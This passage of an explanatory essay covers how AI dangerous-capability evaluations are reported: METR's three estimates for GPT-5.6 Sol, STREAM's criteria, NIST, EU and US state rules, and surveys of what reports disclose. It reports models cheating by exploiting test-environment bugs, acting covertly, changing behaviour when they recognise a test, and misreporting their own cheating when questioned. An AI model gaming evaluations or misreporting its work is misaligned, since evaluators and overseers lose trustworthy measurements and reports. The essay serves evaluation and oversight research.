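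Whether a shortcut should count as a success depends partly on whether a real attacker could use it. A real attacker can search the internet, so a model that finds a published attack may be dangerous even if it couldn't have invented one. If the model found the answer in a file that the evaluators left behind by mistake, its success is much weaker evidence that it could carry out a real attack. Reporting the two kinds of success separately would let readers apply the results to the attackers they have in mind.

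### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could not avoid this question. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. The model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

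| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model might have solved some of these tasks honestly. |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No data remain for several informative long tasks. |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | The model gets credit for work it didn't do. |

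A simplified example shows why the figures are so far apart. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluators drop those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. METR's formula, with a slope of *β* = 1 and only these tasks, would give time horizons of about 11, 32 and 64 hours, respectively. The first estimate is below 16 hours because the model then fails more than half its attempts. The other two are far above 16 hours, where the test has no tasks to confirm them.

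METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, for good reasons. The model didn't show the skill that the task was meant to measure, and the method gives it no reward for breaking the rules. But this is the least cautious choice for a safety case that depends on a low score, because a model that cheated might have succeeded if it had followed the rules.

Excluding cheating runs can bias the estimate, because a model doesn't cheat at random. If it cheats mainly on tasks it finds difficult, the remaining tasks are too easy and the estimate is too high. In this case, losing the data also made the interval so wide that it is compatible with almost any level of ability above 13 hours. CAISI suggests discarding cheating runs when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. The GPT-5.6 Sol results show that the second method can still leave evaluators without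 a reliable measurement.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, because each depended on which attempts METR detected as cheating and how it counted those attempts. METR also thinks the amount of cheating can vary with the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks, so clearer instructions might have produced different figures. The two higher estimates were well above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its tasks unreliable, and the interval for the lowest estimate extended to 40 hours.

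Publishing all three estimates was much more informative than choosing one. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that if METR had reported only 11.3 hours, readers would have concluded that the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6. If it had reported only the highest figure, the model would have seemed far ahead of every other model. The interval around a single estimate leaves out the uncertainty about how to treat cheating. For example, the 95% interval for the first method ends at 40 hours, while the third method gives an estimate of more than 270.

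METR still drew a conclusion about risk, but it had to rely on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The scores came from the company whose model METR was assessing, and a trend can't rule out an exceptional model. Because METR stated what it relied on, readers can judge the conclusion separately from the failed measurement.

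OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) makes the stronger claim that the model does not reach High, a lower threshold than Critical. METR's conclusion about Critical is not enough to support that claim.

METR also disclosed the limits of its independence. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

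### Evaluation awareness

A test result may also fail to reflect ordinary use if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently. This evaluation awareness may lower the score if the model refuses or deliberately does badly, or raise it if the model takes more care than usual.

Some evaluators count how often models mention the test in their written reasoning. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* used another model, o3, to label runs from 2025. In 48.0% of them, GPT-5 reasoned about the purpose of the environment or what it rewarded. In 14.4%, it reasoned that someone was testing its honesty or ethics. Among runs where GPT-5 acted covertly, the rates were 72.4% and 7.2%. These differences don't show that awareness caused or prevented covert behaviour. The rates also varied greatly from one test to another and can't simply be applied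 to capability tests.

METR planted false information about the purpose of some tasks it gave GPT-5, according to a passage Ivanov quotes from METR's report on the model. GPT-5 refused more often when it was told that the task tested dangerous cyber capabilities, or that refusal was the desired behaviour. It rarely mentioned this information in its final output. Because METR controlled what the model was told, this is stronger evidence of an effect than a correlation. But telling the model that refusal was desired may have worked as an instruction, so the refusals don't necessarily mean that it was reacting to being in a test.

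The evidence for newer models is less precise. METR reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This observation doesn't show whether its scores rose or fell as a result.

The International Network says that a model may be aware of a test even if it never mentions one in the transcript, and that measuring this unspoken awareness is still an open research problem. UK AISI found that models often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning, and they could react to signs of a test in the same way. Some of the relevant reasoning may never be written down. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the specific actions that UK AISI classified as cheating. Evaluators may also be unable to see all of the written reasoning, as UK AISI was for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

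Asking the model afterwards what it noticed is not reliable. When UK AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. A model that misreports its actions may also misreport what it noticed.

Evaluators can still disclose how often models mentioned a test, which parts of the transcripts they could read, and how they validated the scanner. Comparing the scores of runs with and without such remarks can mislead, because difficult tasks tend to produce longer transcripts, which give the model more opportunities to mention the test. Lower scores in the runs with remarks may therefore just reflect the difficulty of the tasks.

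A fairer comparison uses the same tasks with and without a particular sign of testing. Such signs can be accidental. Dubois and colleagues mention a test of harmful requests in which error messages contained a folder name that revealed the evaluation. Suppose a model succeeds in 120 of 200 runs without the folder name and 96 of 200 with it. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 22 if the runs are independent. The evaluators could then write: "Showing the folder name lowered the score from 60% to 48%. We removed it, but the model may have recognized the test from other signs, and we could not measure their effect."

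## What reporting standards and legal rules ask for

An evaluator who finds that a folder name changed the score can leave that out of the report, and readers will never know. Reporting standards try to set in advance what a report must contain, and some laws now require some of that content. The most detailed standard for dangerous capabilities is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society.

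STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, baselines, and the interpretation of results. Each criterion sets a minimum, and most list further details. For each criterion, a report earns half a point if it contains the whole minimum and a full point if it also contains all or most of the further details. Some criteria are alternatives, so the full 28 never apply to a single test. Twenty apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, and 23 apply to a test with written answers, an autograder and a human baseline.

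A high total score can mislead. A report with full marks on 18 of 20 criteria, half a point on another and nothing for its account of elicitation would score 92.5%, yet readers couldn't tell whether a low test result showed that the model lacked the capability. McCaslin and colleagues therefore consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short on any criterion. They included half points to recognize honest but incomplete efforts.

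The standard covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, although much of it would also apply to other subjects. It counts only information in the report itself, so a human baseline in a benchmark's original paper gets no credit unless the developer's report includes it too. It assesses only the reporting, so a report can get full marks even if the test was badly flawed and the model is dangerous.

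### From the threat to the threshold

A report has to name the kind of attacker, the route to harm and the capability that would help. In one of STREAM's sample texts, the attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and the worry is that they could get expert advice on laboratory techniques. Without such a description, readers can't judge whether a test is relevant. The score of 83 on the invented troubleshooting test might matter a great deal if the attackers are novices who struggle with laboratory work, but very little if they are a state laboratory that already employs virologists.

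The evaluators must also state whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, they give the score ranges that would be strong evidence and justify them. In the sample text, a score below 60% rules out expert-level troubleshooting. Novices with undergraduate science degrees averaged 60%, and the multiple-choice questions were probably easier than real laboratory work. A model that can't match novices on the easier task is unlikely to give expert help with the harder one. A score of 60% or more wouldn't show that the model has the capability, but would lead to further tests.

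To earn full credit, a report must also state whether the evaluators chose the ranges before or after the test. A developer that sets its threshold after seeing the score can always pass, for example by choosing 90 after a score of 83. STREAM can't prevent this, but a developer that follows it has to disclose that the threshold came second.

The report needs at least one test item with an answer, and a note on whether the item is typical. If evaluators print an unusually easy question, readers will think the model failed at something simple, and a low score will look more reassuring than it is.

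### Items, answer keys and graders

The report has to give the number of items and, if the evaluators used only part of a test, explain how they chose that part. It also has to explain any changes to a published benchmark. For example, OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version of ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols, that it had converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions. OpenAI wanted a harder and more realistic test, but readers who missed the change might compare o3's scores with results on the original.

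STREAM asks for reports to state who wrote the answer key, what qualifications they had, and whether anyone else checked it. In the sample text, two microbiologists write the marking scheme, two others check it, and the evaluators drop five questions on which the checkers disagree. These details are useful, but they don't prove that the remaining questions are sound. Many problems in SWE-bench Verified were faulty even though three experts had reviewed each one.

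If people grade the answers, the report must describe their expertise, their instructions, how they settled disagreements, and whether they knew which answers came from a model. In the example, graders disagree on 23% of the questions and exclude 7% of the responses because they can't reach a consensus. These figures let a reader ask whether the excluded responses were unusual ones in which the model had found a method the graders didn't expect.

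If an autograder grades the answers, the report has to identify the model behind it, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of experts or another autograder. The sample text reports a rank correlation of about 0.8 with three experts on 192 of 1,920 answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rank correlation measures only whether the autograder and the experts put the answers in the same order. An autograder that gave every answer 20 points less than the experts did would have a perfect correlation of 1 but would lower the model's score by 20 points. Readers also need the autograder's error rates on correct and incorrect answers.

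STREAM gives full credit to evaluators who never validated their autograder, or who tested the model under only one set of conditions, as long as they say so and briefly explain why. This is consistent with a reporting standard, but an evaluation with hardly any validation can therefore get a perfect score.

### Elicitation and error bars

The elicitation criteria help ensure that a low score means the model can't do the task. The report must state which version of the model the evaluators tested and whether the developer released it. If they tested only an earlier version, the report must estimate how much its capabilities differ from the released model's to get full credit.

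The report must also list the active safeguards and any attempts to get around them. Developers often remove a model's refusals to find out what it can do, but that version doesn't always score highest. In OpenAI's report on its o1 model, the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the training used to remove refusals may have damaged the other version. Publishing both scores lets a cautious reader use the higher one.

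To meet the minimum for elicitation, evaluators must list the prompts, sampling methods, tools and scaffolds. For full credit, they must also report token and time limits, the temperature, any fine-tuning data and, if possible, example prompts. Writing only "We used custom fine-tuning" would not be enough, because fine-tuning on poor demonstrations can leave most of an ability hidden.

STREAM asks for summary statistics, an uncertainty measure and the number of runs. In its sample text, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, and scores 68.8% in its best run. Readers need the number of runs to interpret the best score as well as the average, because the best score from many runs, like the best from many prompts, is partly due to luck.

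The sample interval also exposes a gap in the standard. The text gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If this describes differences between runs, ten runs would produce an interval of

1.96 × 8.2 / √10 ≈ 5.1 points

in each direction, almost exactly what the sample reports. The interval therefore seems to leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test items, which can be larger. STREAM requires an interval but doesn't require evaluators to name the sources of variation it covers.

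Another criterion asks for results under different conditions. The sample report gives these:

| Conditions | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set-up | 47.3% | 42.1% to 52.5% |
| Better scaffold | 52.6% | 47.9% to 57.3% |
| Better scaffold, higher limits, best of five answers | 63.7% | 58.9% to 68.5% |

If the rule-out threshold were 60%, as in the sample text on troubleshooting, the first two results would rule out the capability and the third would not. A report that gave only the standard score would omit the most important fact for the decision.

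### Baselines and conclusions that could fail

Evaluators who use a human baseline have to report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their scores with error bars, and the time and tools they had. For full credit, evaluators also explain what motivated the participants to do well, because they can fail to draw out people's full ability as easily as a model's. Bored volunteers would produce a low baseline and make a model look more dangerous than it is. For example, if the baseline is also the threshold for flagging a model, a model that scores 63 would be flagged with a baseline of 60 but not with one of 65.

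An expert baseline remains uncertain even with good recruitment. The sample baseline comes from 15 experts with doctorates, who earn $200 an hour plus bonuses. They average 62%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 72%, so there would be little support for a claim that a model scoring 65% "outperforms experts".

When there is no human baseline, evaluators have to explain why and offer another point of reference. Recruiting people may be too expensive or legally difficult, or earlier models may already have far exceeded human experts. A comparison with existing models is cheap, but if each new model only has to be no more dangerous than the best current one, the accepted level of danger can rise a little with every release.

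The last group of criteria requires the report to state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether the evaluators had registered this interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. In the sample text, the developer tells two government institutes before testing that it will raise the risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. Two of these conditions are that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks and that it improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points. A developer that has committed to such a rule can't easily explain away an alarming result. The rule could still be too lenient, but outsiders would be able to object to it.

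STREAM also asks for a forecast of how much better tools and prompts might improve the model over the next three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months if the developer will release the model's weights. This forecast corresponds to the margin for later improvements in a safety case. The report must also say how long the safety team had to consider the results and whether anyone disagreed, which readers couldn't learn from a statement that the team "concluded" the risk was medium. In the sample, three of eight team members object to the risk rating, and the text explains each objection and what management did about it.

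### What other templates add

None of STREAM's 28 criteria calls for reporting how often the model cheated or showed signs of recognizing the test. This omission matters more for agent tasks than for written questions, because agents have more opportunities to find a shortcut. For example, a report could give only METR's lowest time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol and still meet STREAM's requirements for a summary statistic and an interval.

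Guidance from NIST fills part of this gap. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The draft has sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks, though on any subject.

According to the Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the draft recommends that evaluators share details and data, consider publishing results for individual items, and qualify their claims. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice and warns that the statistical analysis may not account for the effects of prompt format or the test environment.

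The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and treat transcripts as necessary for meaningful safety evaluation of agents. In their own work on τ-bench, the customer-service test, they found from transcripts that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which final scores did not reveal. They also object that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, because they think users need to know about inconsistency between runs.

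AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on it throughout its July 2026 guidance, but links to the January text. The network adds several records that an outsider would need to repeat a test, including the company that served the model, the exact version of the evaluation code, and the full logs of both the model and the autograder. It wants evaluators to label each log so that nobody mistakes a trial run for the final one, and to report any signs that the model recognized it was being tested alongside the results.

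Some templates cover the evaluators more than the test. Audit cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, describe the context of an evaluation, such as what computing power and data the evaluators could use and whether anyone independent reviewed their work. The post by Canada's industry department, ISED, sets out principles for developers, governments and independent testers, and presents them as consistent with AI 800-2 and the network's guidance.

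| Document | What it adds to STREAM | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 (draft) | Results for individual items, transcripts, and automated benchmarks on any subject | Other types of test, and consistency as an objective in its own right |
| The network's guidance | A log of every set-up tried, separate data for tuning, and signs of evaluation awareness | How to interpret results, and most problems specific to agents |
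| Audit cards | The evaluators' resources and arrangements for independent review | STREAM's detailed criteria for chemical and biological tests |
| ISED's post | Different levels of disclosure for different audiences, and the evaluator's relationship with the developer | Detailed criteria for particular dangers |

The best report on a dangerous capability would combine several of these. It would follow STREAM in describing the threat, the threshold and the baseline, follow the network's guidance in giving the history of the elicitation, and include an audit card to show whether the evaluators were able to do good work.

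NIST invited comments on its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) from 7 August to 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework is a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's own goals, and Corporate Compliance Insights' *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* emphasizes its flexibility. The framework's published abstract describes practical guidance on conducting assessments but mentions no required contents for evaluation reports. For an evaluator who wants a list of what to report, one of NIST's "zero drafts", early texts meant to speed up formal standards, is more useful because it lists fields for public documentation of models and datasets.

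Uplift experiments, which measure how much a model helps people, need further rules. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run such studies, and advise evaluators to disclose how they designed the task and chose the measurements. These choices affect what a study can show. For example, participants may have days to learn a skill that an attacker could practise for months, and may have to make a harmless substance instead of a dangerous one. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a draft about this type of evaluation.

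### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Their technical documentation must describe the evaluation methods, criteria, metrics and results, and how the developers identified limitations. They must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request but don't have to publish it.

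The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements. As the International Network notes, Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to demonstrate the internal validity, external validity and reproducibility of their evaluations. These are three of the four properties in the RAND working paper by Paskov and colleagues.

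The appendix also requires developers to reduce the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, using methods at least as good as the state of the art. Their elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could do, as well as the tools and scaffolds that ordinary users will have. The cyber template for safety cases assumes the same about attackers, but the Code makes it a commitment that the AI Office can examine. Signatories must also appoint qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a genuine search finds no suitable evaluator.

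The developer puts the results in a Model Report and sends it to the AI Office around the time of release. In the report, the developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The requirement to state those conditions is close to STREAM's criterion on falsification. The report also describes the access and resources that internal and external evaluators had.

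For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples would help officials understand the test but are too few to validate it. If a fault affected 10% of the transcripts, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five contained it.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if it is needed to assess or reduce risks, and they can remove information that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The public may therefore be unable to tell whether a developer met the requirements of Appendix 3.

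The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, order corrective measures, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate models matters most for data quality because it lets the Commission check a score as well as the developer's description of how it was obtained.

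### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires more public disclosure but much less detail. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. When those with annual revenue above $500 million release a new model or substantially change an existing one, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of risks from using models inside the company.

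The law doesn't require developers to report the number of test items, error bars, a description of elicitation or evidence of validity. A few sentences might satisfy a developer's duty to summarize its results. A violation, including a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. A claim that tests "ruled out" a capability could be misleading if the developer knew that the elicitation was poor. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and with so little disclosure, outsiders would struggle to show that a statement didn't qualify.

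SB 53 could still give the voluntary standards some force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. A developer that ignored a final version of AI 800-2 would have to leave it out of that description or explain why it ignored it.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure, a stronger rule on evaluation data than California's. After negotiations with the governor, the state revised the act to resemble California's SB 53, with public frameworks and summaries of risk assessments. Of the three sets of rules, only Europe's requires developers to show that their evaluations are valid.

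### Withholding details without losing trust

Evaluators may withhold details to keep hazardous material private, prevent contamination, or protect a trade secret such as a scaffold. STREAM allows developers to black out parts of the sample item as long as readers can still see how complex the task is.

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with NIST's AI testing centre, shows how much evaluators can disclose without publishing the questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts curated the 600 questions and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best were roughly 67% accurate. The company kept the data private so that models couldn't learn the answers. Readers can learn something about the quality of the questions from this description, but they have to trust Scale that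 the questions are unambiguous.

Secrecy about elicitation is harder to accommodate. If a model scored low even with the developer's best private scaffold, that scaffold is the main reason to believe the result. Leaving it out of the report protects the company's investment but deprives readers of that evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed three tiers of disclosure for such problems, so that fewer people see the more hazardous details.

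Under STREAM, a developer can omit sensitive details without losing credit if its report confirms that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes an attestation from that party. California's weaker rule lets developers redact their public documents to protect trade secrets or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

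The value of an attestation depends on how strict the reviewer is. In the earlier example, a reader who considered strong and weak elicitation equally likely put the chance that a low-scoring model was dangerous at 0.11. If a reviewer approved every strong evaluation and half of the weak ones, approval would lower that chance only to about 0.08. If the reviewer approved one in ten of the weak ones, approval would lower it to about 0.04. A statement that the developer "shared its methods" with an institute, without the institute's judgment of them, would leave the chance at 0.11.

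STREAM doesn't specify how thorough the reviewer must be, so the reviewer needs to explain in the statement what they checked. A useful statement might read: "We read the full prompts and 50 transcripts that we chose at random, and reran 20 of the 100 items with our own scaffold. We consider the elicitation adequate for attackers with undergraduate training. The developer could not change this statement." The last sentence matters because OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organizations, sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and transparency.

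An outside body can also run the test itself, as NIST does in its evaluation programme. That removes the suspicion that a developer chose its best run, but if the outside body gives every model the same standard set-up, it may still underestimate what some of them can do.

### Burden, box-ticking and gaming

Safety teams often write their reports under severe time pressure, and a long checklist could take time away from testing. McCaslin and colleagues reply that STREAM mostly asks for information that a rigorous evaluation would already have produced. They wrote sample answers, found that many criteria needed only a few sentences, and provide a three-page template. Their claim that the information would already exist is plausible for the number of items or the temperature, which evaluators can copy from their records. It is less convincing for expert baselines or tests under several conditions,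 although STREAM accepts an explanation in place of either.

Small evaluators have more reason than large companies to object to these reporting requirements. The International Network acknowledges that evaluators with few resources may have to prioritize, and says that what they should put first is still an open question. When they argue that a model lacks a capability, a description of how they tried to elicit it seems the best choice.

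Box-ticking is a more serious danger, since AI developers could learn to fill in STREAM's template as mechanically as some chemical companies justified their reliability grades. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. For instance, a report has to state the expertise of the people who wrote the answer key, whereas a looser standard might only require a description of how the evaluators "developed the test". Concrete questions are harder to answer with empty phrases and make scoring more consistent. Five people tried out a late draft on two published reports, and their feedback led to clearer wording. But McCaslin and colleagues give no figure for how closely the five agreed, though under STREAM, evaluators who use human graders should report one.

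Developers could also game the score by choosing which evaluations to include. STREAM grades each evaluation that appears in a report, so a developer can raise its average by dropping a poorly documented test, and can drop an alarming one without losing points. Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances, and McCaslin and colleagues accept that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored one of these. A template also can't stop a company from lying, and they cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, as an example.

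Registering the evaluation plan in advance would deal with selective reporting better than adding more reporting criteria. If a developer gives an independent body the list of tests, the thresholds and the planned analysis before testing begins, the body can later compare them with the published report. The developer could still drop a test for a good reason, such as a broken answer key, but it would have to say why.

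## Surveys of what published reports disclose

Researchers have used STREAM and other checklists to find out what developers' test reports leave out, including reports that predate STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other surveys cover outside evaluators' reports, leaderboards and thousands of academic papers.

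### Reports on chemical and biological tests

For most of the tests in the three reports, two of the researchers independently checked every applicable STREAM criterion. They noted the relevant passages, marked the criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, and recorded their reasons. All three researchers then discussed the marks, settling most disagreements by consensus and a few by majority vote. Before finalizing the results, they sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams, who could point out anything the researchers had missed or misread. The marks for Gemini are a little less reliable because, for lack of time, only one researcher marked that report before the group discussion.

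Reed and colleagues then took the best mark that any test in any report had earned on each of 23 criteria. By this measure, the companies had fully met 8 criteria, partly met another 8, and not met the other 7 at all. No report contained an example test question, an adequate account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed its conclusions.

These totals combine the best parts of three documents, and no single test came close to them. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. All three companies used versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the scores of human experts. Since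 at least one company published each of these details, the others probably could have too.

Reed and colleagues examined only three reports, one per company. They chose companies that already published a lot about these tests, because some competitors had released no report or too little to compare. The results therefore probably make the industry's reporting in spring 2025 look better than it was. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the results may not describe current reports either.

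The three coders had also helped write STREAM. They knew what each criterion was meant to capture, but outsiders might have judged borderline cases differently, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge. The paper's main text doesn't report how often the first two coders agreed, which would have shown how much the marks depended on who gave them.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, checked eight companies' documents for elicitation methods, taking one model from each company. It did so because the European Code of Practice requires state-of-the-art elicitation. It found such methods for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and recorded "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

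The three leaders differed in how specific they were. Anthropic described tools, flexible token limits and prompts that it had revised after studying the model's failures. Google DeepMind gave the number of attempts for its cyber tests, between 10 and 50. OpenAI mentioned custom training, scaffolds and prompting but didn't say which tests it had used them in, so its statement was of little help in interpreting any particular score.

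More recent grades show a similar divide. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. For risk assessment, its July edition gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D−, and the other four an F. Each grade combines six indicators, so readers can't tell from it which details a company left out.

### Who ran the tests, and on what terms

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) checked 20 reports on leading AI models from 2023 to 2025 for context beyond the questions and prompts, such as who paid the testers and how long they had. They scored nine components of each report by hand as absent (0), minimal (1) or comprehensive (2). The components included the evaluators' identity, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and the limitations of the work.

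The 20 reports scored an average of 0.86 out of 2. They scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Only seven gave any details of the evaluators' access to the model, their computing power or their time. Only three covered how the organization had chosen its evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even those three mostly described the people hired for human baselines rather than the evaluators. None stated when its findings would become out of date, for example after a certain amount of further training.

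Based on the paper's scores for individual reports, the seven from METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes averaged about 0.98, against 0.80 for the 13 from developers, a comparison the paper doesn't make. But all seven scored zero for integrity, so readers couldn't tell from the reports how independent the evaluators were.

Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44. Reed and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute each surveyed one report per company, so they could have reached a different view of a company by choosing another of its reports.

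Staufer and colleagues accept that a three-point scale loses detail. For instance, the OpenAI system card and a paper on Cohere's Aya model both discussed limitations, but the Aya paper covered weaknesses in its prompting and the reproducibility of its results, while the system card mainly covered what OpenAI had been unable to test. The 20 reports were not a random sample, so the average of 0.86 describes these reports and not the whole industry.

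*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on many kinds of openness besides evaluation, identifies some of the same weaknesses. Companies usually disclosed test results but disclosed less about methods, reproducibility, third-party involvement, and the overlap between test questions and training data. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index concludes that transparency got worse, but part of the fall may be due to new indicators and the addition of Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

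### Large collections of results and papers

Hand-coding limits a survey to a few dozen documents. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses software to gather published results from leaderboards, testing tools and contributors, and to check which details accompany them. The collection covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The abstract reports 101,843 results and the main text 101,955, a difference too small to affect the findings.

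The software sorted these results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and checked each one for the minimum information needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, the minimum was the temperature and the token limit. For agent tests, it also included the testing software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Only 3.5% of the combinations had all of this information. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, and both the plan and the limits were missing from every agent test.

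Information about the benchmarks themselves was also sparse. The median benchmark had three of the 28 details (10.7%) that Reuel and colleagues looked for. Scores were always present, but background such as a benchmark's purpose and known limitations was usually missing. The checklist was a little harsh, because one of the 28 details, whether the benchmark is still maintained, was a field that Reuel and colleagues had introduced themselves and nobody had filled in yet.

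For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported results. The outsiders' entries contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' entries contained none. The zero is probably due as much to how the entries were collected as to what developers disclosed. Some developers do disclose token limits, since Hochlehnert and colleagues found them for many of the published results in their own survey, but a setting described in a long PDF may never reach a leaderboard.

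The 96.5% with missing settings describes what a reader of these public sources would find, not the share of evaluators who omit settings. Only 30 organizations contributed to the collection, and a single leaderboard without a column for temperature could account for thousands of gaps. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organizations had reported the same metric, scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the comparison ignores sampling error. Where settings are missing, a reader can't distinguish those from differences caused by the set-up.

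Academic papers disclose little more than leaderboards do, even though they have more room to describe methods. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audits papers that test named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. The audit was first published in May 2026, and its September revision covers 18,574 papers, with disclosure rates from the 4,766 whose full text the researchers could retrieve.

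| Detail | Share of full-text papers that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off, for models with that option | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.18% |

The last figure is 36 of 3,052 papers. The share rose from 0.60% for papers published in 2023 to 3.00% for those from the first months of 2026.

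DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a language model, coded the papers. Gringras and Salahshoor independently coded a sample to check its more subjective judgements, such as whether an abstract's conclusions were about one model or about AI in general. Where the two of them disagreed, another language model applied the coding rules under Gringras's direction.

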